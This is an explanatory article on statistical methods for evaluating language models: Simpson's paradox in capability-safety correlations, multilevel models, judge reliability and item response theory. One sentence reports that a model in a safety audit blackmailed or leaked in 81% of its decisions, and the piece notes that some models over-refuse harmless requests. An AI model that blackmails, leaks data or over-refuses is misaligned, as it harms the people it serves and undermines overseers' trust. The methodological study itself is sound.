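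Agreement between two benchmarks can depend more on how they score answers than on what they test. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by a language model. When the researchers divided the formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

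Whether capability seems to matter can depend on which statistic is used within a single benchmark. The July audit included R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

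Small sets of models can also produce a correlation by chance. Across the audit's first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks in another test, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

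Desai and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, which accounts for the similar scores of related models. This does not separate differences between families from differences within them, which would be hard with 53 models from 31 families. Scores on two safety tests could therefore correlate across the industry because some developers' models do well on both, even if the tests produce different safety rankings of one developer's models.

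### Which figure to believe when pooled and split data differ

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher accuracy on MMLU went with fewer successful attacks (r = −0.47). Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03, so a model was no safer in a language in which it did unusually well on MMLU.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a rule for choosing between such figures, based on what caused what. To find the total effect of capability on safety, we should split the data by anything that influences both, because a common cause can make them move together even if neither affects the other. We should not split by a consequence of capability.

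Developers are a likely common cause, since they decide how much to spend on capability and how to train for safety. Suppose that developer P is rich and careful and developer Q is neither. Each has five models, and this invented table gives the average share of test runs in which the models acted safely:

| | Less capable models | More capable models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 96% (1 model) | 92% (4 models) | −4 points |
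| Developer Q | 70% (4 models) | 60% (1 model) | −10 points |
| Both | 75.2% | 85.6% | +10.4 points |

More capable models look safer in the pooled data only because P made most of them. If nothing besides the developer affects both capability and safety, the figures for each developer are causal effects, and making a model more capable lowers its safety by 4 points at P and 10 at Q. Under Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem, an action that lowers safety in every group must lower it overall, provided it does not change the groups' shares. Upgrading a model does not move it to another developer, so the pooled gain cannot be a causal effect.

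The same percentages could come from another experiment in which the pooled figure is right. Suppose one developer runs an old version of a model and a more capable new version on the same 500 tasks, each of which offers a shortcut that breaks a rule. The old version notices the problem in 100 runs and the new version in 400. When they notice it, the old version acts safely in 96% of runs and the new one in 92%. When they don't, the figures are 70% and 60%. Across all 500 runs, the old version again acts safely 75.2% of the time and the new one 85.6%.

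In this case, a more capable model notices the problem more often, and this is the main reason the new version is safer. The developer wants to know the upgrade's overall effect, which is a gain of 10.4 points. Splitting the runs by whether the model noticed the problem would hide the benefit of noticing more often and make a good upgrade look harmful. The split figures may not even isolate capability's other effects, because the old version probably noticed only the most obvious problems, so the runs in each row involve different tasks.

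The two experiments produce identical percentages, so no statistical test on them could show which comparison to use. Arah (2008) makes the same argument to epidemiologists in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*.

Some variables could be either a cause or a consequence. For example, a developer may give its most capable models extra safety training because it considers them more dangerous. If we want to know what usually happens when this developer builds a more capable model, we should not split the models by safety training, because the extra training is part of the effect. To find the effect of capability when safety training is the same, we should compare models that had similar amounts of it and adjust for anything else that affects both the training and the outcome.

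Splitting models by one common cause may not be enough. A developer's newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training, so release period can distort a comparison even within one developer. The audit's within-developer correlations do not adjust for release period. Pearl describes how a correlation can keep reversing as an analyst adjusts for more variables. For example, students who smoke might get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and family income.

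Selecting models by something that depends on both capability and safety can also create a correlation between the two. Suppose that half of all models are capable and half are safe, independently, and that developers release only models that are capable, safe or both. Then all the released models that are not capable are safe, but only half of the capable ones are. A researcher who tested only released models would find that capable models are less likely to be safe, although neither property affects the other.

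### Is bias spillover a case of Simpson's paradox?

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) studied whether training a model to be less biased about gender makes it more biased about other attributes, an effect they call bias spillover. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is always an option such as "Not answerable". The other half include that information.

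The researchers trained three small models on the gender questions, then tested them on the others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about physical appearance:

| | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

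Paraschou and colleagues write that their findings align with Simpson's paradox, but the findings do not fit the strict definition because accuracy fell on only one kind of question. It rose by more on the other kind, and the total is close to the average of the two. A full reversal was practically impossible because the mix of questions was almost the same before and after training. The mix changed slightly for Mistral, which gave no valid answer to some questions before training, so its total is 6.5 rather than 7.1.

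Some researchers use the term more loosely. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) also counts cases where effects differ between subgroups and some oppose the total. The spillover result fits that definition, but it calls for a different response from the example of developers P and Q, where the pooled difference was a wrong estimate of capability's effect. The pooled gain in the spillover result is a correct average for an even mix of questions, but it hides harm in the ambiguous half. If more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous, Llama's overall accuracy would have fallen.

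Averaging over attributes hides harm in the same way. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by an average of 3.7 points, but this includes the gender questions, some of which the researchers had used for training. The average gain over the other nine categories was only 0.3 points. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for race but fell by 14.3 for appearance, 5.6 for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability.

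The losses are real, but some may not reflect increased bias. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means that the model named a person when it should have declined to. Accuracy does not distinguish between naming the stereotyped person and naming the other one, so part of the change could be a greater tendency to name someone. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the correlation with capability was −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions and +0.77 for its questions with enough information to answer.

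### Making one model more capable

Someone who knows only a new model's capability score can reasonably use a correlation across similar models to make a rough guess about its safety. But a developer who plans to make an existing model more capable needs to know how that model's safety would change, and models that other companies trained on different data with different safety methods provide little evidence about that.

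Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. The developer can change the model's size, other training or reasoning time while keeping its safety training fixed, and run every version on the same prompts. If the developer would normally adjust the safety training for a more capable model, it should also test the version it intends to release. The result applies to the kind of upgrade tested and may not carry over to others, just as the effect of size differed between the two model families in the benchmark of performance targets.

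Data across models can still refute some general claims, such as the claim that high capability is enough to make a model safe. In the audit, DeepSeek-V3 scored about as high on capability as o3-mini and blackmailed or leaked in 81% of its decisions.

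## Which designs and statistics recover the individual level?

A developer who runs two versions of a model on the same prompts can see how the result on each prompt changed, but some of those changes will be noise. Measuring each unit more than once, as when annotators answer the same question twice, separates real differences from noise. Multilevel models use the repeated measurements to estimate how much the units differ and to improve the estimate for each one. These methods need data on individual units, so someone who has only totals must rely on bounds such as Duncan and Davis's.

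### Measuring the same unit again

Suppose that each unit has its own true mean and that these means have variance *v* across units. Single measurements of a unit vary around its mean with variance *s*². If researchers measure every unit *n* times and average the results, the averages have variance

*v* + *s*²/*n*

With one measurement per unit, researchers can estimate only the sum *v* + *s*², where *v* is the variance of true values across units and *s*² is the variance of repeated measurements of the same unit. Adding more units does not separate the two. With *n* measurements per unit, where *n* is at least two, the differences between measurements of the same unit give *s*², and subtracting *s*²/*n* from the variance of the unit means leaves *v*.

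What a researcher needs to repeat depends on the claim. A claim about one prompt requires more responses to that prompt. A claim about a topic requires more prompts, because 1,000 responses to one prompt are evidence about that prompt only. A claim about a training method requires new training runs.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against "pseudoreplication", or treating dependent observations as independent. Suppose a team samples 50 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between prompts, is 0.5. The 5,000 responses estimate the overall mean about as precisely as 196 independent responses would (5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5)). Lin recommends choosing the unit of analysis before the experiment and reporting the intraclass correlation afterwards. Averaging within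 each unit first is fine if the claim is about those averages.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, split the variance of benchmark results into these two parts. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, compares two tasks on which language models averaged about 83%. One involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Retrying a failed question should therefore help more often on the argument task, even though average accuracy is about the same.

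Each repeat must also be a new measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had language models score the same answers three times, but 99.8% of the repeated scores were at first exact copies because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the models were perfectly consistent.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

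A multilevel model fits all the units together and treats each unit's parameters as draws from a shared distribution. For example, a researcher might steer a model with strength *x* and record an honesty score *y* several times for each prompt *i*:

*y* = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>*x* + noise

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the prompt's score without steering and β<sub>i</sub> is the effect of steering on that prompt. A model with random intercepts lets α<sub>i</sub> vary but assumes that steering has the same effect β on every prompt. Adding random slopes lets β<sub>i</sub> vary too, usually following a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. The share of prompts that move the wrong way is then Φ(−β/τ), by the earlier formula for opposite signs.

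A model with only random intercepts can give the wrong slope within groups, because its estimate can mix in the relation between group means. Researchers can avoid this by splitting *x* into its group mean and each unit's deviation from that mean, and giving each part its own slope. For the chatbot whose users seemed to dislike length, this recovers the positive slope within each kind of question.

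*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) used a multilevel model to compare nine systems that search for relevant documents. The model gave each dataset and each query a random intercept to account for its difficulty, and let each system's performance vary by type of task. Variation by task matters for a specialist such as ReasonEmbed, which was the best system on nine of 12 datasets that require reasoning but scored 48.5 out of 100 at finding duplicate questions. The other five systems built on large language models scored at least 81 at finding duplicates.

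The model still assumes that a system's advantage is the same on every dataset of one task type. On two question-answering datasets that both require searching Wikipedia, ReasonEmbed scored 6.5 points higher than a rival system, DIVER, on one and 21.4 points lower on the other. A random slope would let each system's advantage vary between datasets.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses random slopes to correct the scores of a language model that grades answers, with a separate intercept and slope for each grading rubric. Five human-scored examples alone are too few to determine a rubric's slope, so the method also uses information from the other rubrics. The paper advises fixing the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores if a rubric's slope is probably below about 0.3, because the judge's scores then have almost no relation to human ones.

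### Partial pooling

The method for borrowing information from other units is partial pooling. In its simplest form, the estimate for a unit is

*w* × unit mean + (1 − *w*) × group mean, where *w* = *v*/(*v* + *s*²/*n*)

Suppose a model fails on 60% of 25 responses in one category of prompts, while the categories average 40%. If *v* is 0.01 and *s*² is 0.25, then *s*²/*n* is also 0.01, so *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 50%. The weight rises with the number of responses:

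| Responses in the category | *w* | Estimate if 60% of them failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 43% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 59% |

The formula gives the *w* that minimises the blend's expected squared error, *w*²*s*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*v*. The unit's own mean has an expected squared error of *s*²/*n*, and the group mean has one of *v* because the unit may differ from its group. With 25 responses, either mean alone is typically off by 10 percentage points and the blend by 7.

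Researchers can check whether pooling helps by testing predictions on held-out data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this in a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using the internet on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted one statistical model with a separate effect for each task and another that partially pooled the effects across tasks. Both allowed for differences in participants' skill, and the researchers chose the partially pooled model by cross-validation.

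Multilevel models can also stop a large group from dominating an overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The multilevel model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. But neither overall figure matches Claude's accuracy in either domain, so the separate estimates are more useful.

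### Why more test items cannot fix the choice of judge

Measurements often have several sources of error. A chatbot's score may depend on the questions, the language model that judges its answers, and chance. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much variance each source contributes. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the theory's two stages. A "G study" estimates the variances, and a "D study" uses those estimates to choose the number of questions, judges or occasions.

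Anand applied the theory to chatbots that language models score on a scale from 0 to 5. With *I* questions and *J* judges, the error variance when comparing two chatbots depends on

*V*<sub>item</sub>/*I* + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/*J* + *V*<sub>rest</sub>/(*IJ*)

*V*<sub>item</sub> measures how much the chatbots' relative scores change from question to question, and *V*<sub>judge</sub> measures how much they change from judge to judge. A judge who is equally harsh on every chatbot adds nothing to *V*<sub>judge</sub>. *V*<sub>rest</sub> covers everything else, including noise. With a single judge, adding questions shrinks the *V*<sub>item</sub> and *V*<sub>rest</sub> terms towards zero but does not reduce the *V*<sub>judge</sub> term.

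Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between chatbots. It has the same form as the weight *w*, with real variance divided by real variance plus error. If *V*<sub>system</sub> is the real variance between chatbots, one judge can never achieve a reliability above

*V*<sub>system</sub>/(*V*<sub>system</sub> + *V*<sub>judge</sub>)

Anand estimated these limits from 350,000 judgments. The judgments covered 42 combinations of model and prompt setup on three public benchmarks, plus a slightly different set of systems on a fourth set of questions chosen to separate chatbots well. For six current judges, the single-judge limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench, 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.92 on Arena-Hard and 0.93 on the fourth set. Before rounding, the MT-Bench limit is just below the conventional target of 0.8, so one judge could not reach the target with any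 number of questions, but five judges could reach it with 30. The MT-Bench estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

The formula implies a limit, but the size of that limit depends on the judges and the method. When Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a near-duplicate, the MT-Bench limit fell to 0.60 and the number of judges required rose to 25. In a smaller experiment where judges chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.99. But with pairwise judging, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this effect by showing each pair in both orders.

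Asking one language model many times for a numerical estimate has a similar limit. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows that with *M* models, the remaining uncertainty cannot fall below the variance between models divided by *M*, however many times each is asked. Adding a model from a second company may help little. On one of the paper's data sets, estimates from two companies' models had a correlation of 0.985, about the same as the 0.983 between repeated estimates from a single model.

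Agreement between judges also does not show that they are right. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of human experts and with how much each teacher's students learned. The models agreed more with one another than with the experts, and their ratings were often negatively related to learning. Choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in error, and combining the models made the relation with learning worse. Adding judges reduces errors that differ between them but not a bias they share.

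### Item response models

Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version, model *m* passes question *j* with probability

σ(*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>m</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>))

where σ is the logistic function, θ<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the question's difficulty and *a*<sub>j</sub> is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Because difficulty has its own parameter, researchers can compare models that answered different questions. This could correct the comparison of models A and B in the invented safety evaluation, where A's test contained far more adversarial prompts.

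Ability in this sense differs from accuracy. If two models each pass a different one of two questions, both have 50% accuracy, but the model that passed the question with higher discrimination gets the higher ability estimate.

Standard item response theory assumes that one ability explains all the results and that responses are independent once we know that ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the independence assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. Each question must also have the same difficulty and discrimination for every model. If two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly, the question shows "differential item functioning", a term that *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) takes from research on human tests.

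The single-ability assumption fails for safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to results from eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the language models' abilities. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers interpreted them as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Language models that scored well on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a third, which penalises refusing harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A model that refuses too much can therefore have the same average safety score as one that refuses too little.

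In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether questions work the same way across five families of models, such as Llama and Qwen. After adjusting for ability on many dimensions, they measured how much each question still favoured some families, then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least such bias. To avoid circularity, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and rescored models from another.

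The overall rankings barely changed, but many close comparisons reversed. In four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point swapped places, compared with 11–25% for random halves of similar content and difficulty. The fifth showed no such excess. A lead of less than a point can therefore depend on which questions the benchmark includes. But Zheng and Yang's selection is not necessarily fairer, since a question may favour a family because it tests a skill that family really has.

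Item response models can also find faulty questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models to look for questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". When questions with no single best answer were excluded, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong answer key, according to a language model that weighed the judgments of several others. A low correlation between one question and the total score is weaker evidence of a fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that it may only mean that the benchmark measures several things.

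### Mixture models and clusters that are not there

Partial pooling usually assumes that units vary smoothly around a mean. A mixture model instead assumes that they belong to a few hidden clusters, each with its own distribution, and estimates each cluster's size and position. Mixture models suit annotators who split into opposing groups, but they can return clusters even when none exist.

When a mixture model finds too many clusters, the usual cause is a wrong assumption about their shape. Suppose the effects of a steering vector form one continuous but lopsided distribution. A normal curve is symmetric, so with enough data two normal curves will fit better than one, and three may fit better still. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the estimated probability of any particular finite number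 of clusters goes to zero as the data grow, so the method keeps adding clusters.

With too few responses per prompt, different spreads of failure rates can be impossible to tell apart, however many prompts we test. Suppose half of all prompts fail 30% of the time and the other half fail 70% of the time. In another population, failure rates are spread evenly between about 15% and 85%. Both spreads are symmetric, with the same mean and variance, so with up to three responses per prompt they produce the same distribution of results. With four responses per prompt, the largest difference is in the share of prompts that fail exactly twice, which is 26.5% for the two clusters and 27.2% for the even spread. Detecting this difference reliably would take tens of thousands of prompts.

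*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes two remedies for wrong cluster shapes, allowing more flexible clusters or merging clusters that overlap. Researchers can also form clusters from half of each unit's measurements and test whether they predict the other half better than a single smooth distribution does. The same caution applies to grouping examples before looking for circuits. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) says that asking for the "true" number of clusters is meaningless when researchers use clusters only as a convenient description.

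### Reporting a distribution

A researcher who has measured individual units can report how they vary, for example with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. But the percentiles of the estimates are not those of the true values. Raw unit means spread too widely because they include noise, while partially pooled estimates spread too little because each one moves towards the group mean. Their variances are *v*/*w* and *wv*, respectively, when the true variance is *v*. In the earlier example, with 25 responses per category and normally distributed rates, this gives:

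| | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | Categories that fail more than 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 14 points | 22% | 7.9% |
| True rates | 10 points | 27% | 2.3% |
| Partially pooled rates | 7 points | 31% | 0.2% |

Counting dangerous categories from the raw rates would give more than three times the true number, and counting them from the pooled estimates would miss about nine in ten. The researcher should instead take percentiles from the fitted distribution, which has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

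A report on the effect of a change to a model should include the share of units that move in the opposite direction from the average. A simple count is enough only if the measurements are nearly free of noise. Otherwise the researcher needs an estimate of the real spread in effects, such as τ. It also helps to state how many units get worse by enough to matter.

Researchers should report the worst group's failure rate with an interval, but the highest observed rate tends to overstate that group's true rate. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% on each of 20 topics, and a researcher samples 50 independent responses per topic. The highest observed rate will average about 18.5%. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for her choosing the topic because its rate was high. She can use a 99.75% interval for every topic, which gives at least 95% confidence that all 20 intervals contain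 the true rates, or she can test the worst topic again on new prompts and report the new result.

### The cost of repeats

Repeated measurement takes many samples, so researchers have looked for ways to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once the estimates are precise enough or more data would barely improve them. In nine evaluations of about 200 questions with ten attempts each, it would have avoided 57–97% of the attempts while changing the overall scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale.

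Those savings apply to estimating an average score, not to finding the few prompts that sometimes fail. The method samples more cautiously when the success rate falls below 1%, because a rare success at a dangerous task matters, but none of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested that feature separately. Pilditch also warns that broad groupings reach the target precision sooner but can hide differences within them.

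### Too few groups and too many tests

Multilevel models need enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. With six developers, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between developers runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, even if we know each developer's average exactly and those averages follow a normal distribution. Testing more prompts would not narrow this interval. Lin recommends using corrections designed for small numbers of groups, or checking how much the conclusions depend on the method.

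Item response models have the same problem when few AI models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme values inwards, much as partial pooling does, raised this to 68%. By contrast, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports stable results from only 12 models chosen to cover a wide range of ability. However, it estimated difficulty but not discrimination, and checked stability by removing one model at a time, which is a milder test than splitting the models in half.

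Testing many subgroups makes false positives more likely. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no subgroup differs, she has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no separate correction because it estimates everything together. The model's partial pooling does pull chance extremes towards the mean, but it doesn't correct for trying ten ways of dividing the data and reporting the most striking one. Lin advises deciding how to handle multiple tests before running the experiment.

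### When partial pooling hides an outlier

The weight *w* minimises the average error over all units, so the error for an unusual unit can be large. Suppose a developer samples 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. All but one of the prompts have true failure rates near 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other fails 30% of the time. Even with the outlier included, the estimated variance between prompts is small, and *w* is about 0.31. If 15 of the 50 responses to the unusual prompt fail, partial pooling reduces its estimated failure rate from 30% to about 11%.

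Assumptions made before seeing the data can have the same effect. Luettgau and colleagues compared coding and reasoning, and assumed a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains was below 0.2 log-odds. The two domains were actually 1.8 log-odds apart. Thousands of questions were enough to override the assumption, but with only ten per domain, it would have made the two estimates nearly equal.

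Reporting each unit's raw rate beside the pooled estimate reveals such cases. Researchers can also replace the normal distribution with one that allows occasional extreme values, so that the model pulls a true outlier less toward the mean. The most direct check is to sample the suspicious unit again. With 500 responses to the unusual prompt instead of 50, *w* rises to 0.82, and if 30% of them fail, the pooled estimate is about 25%.
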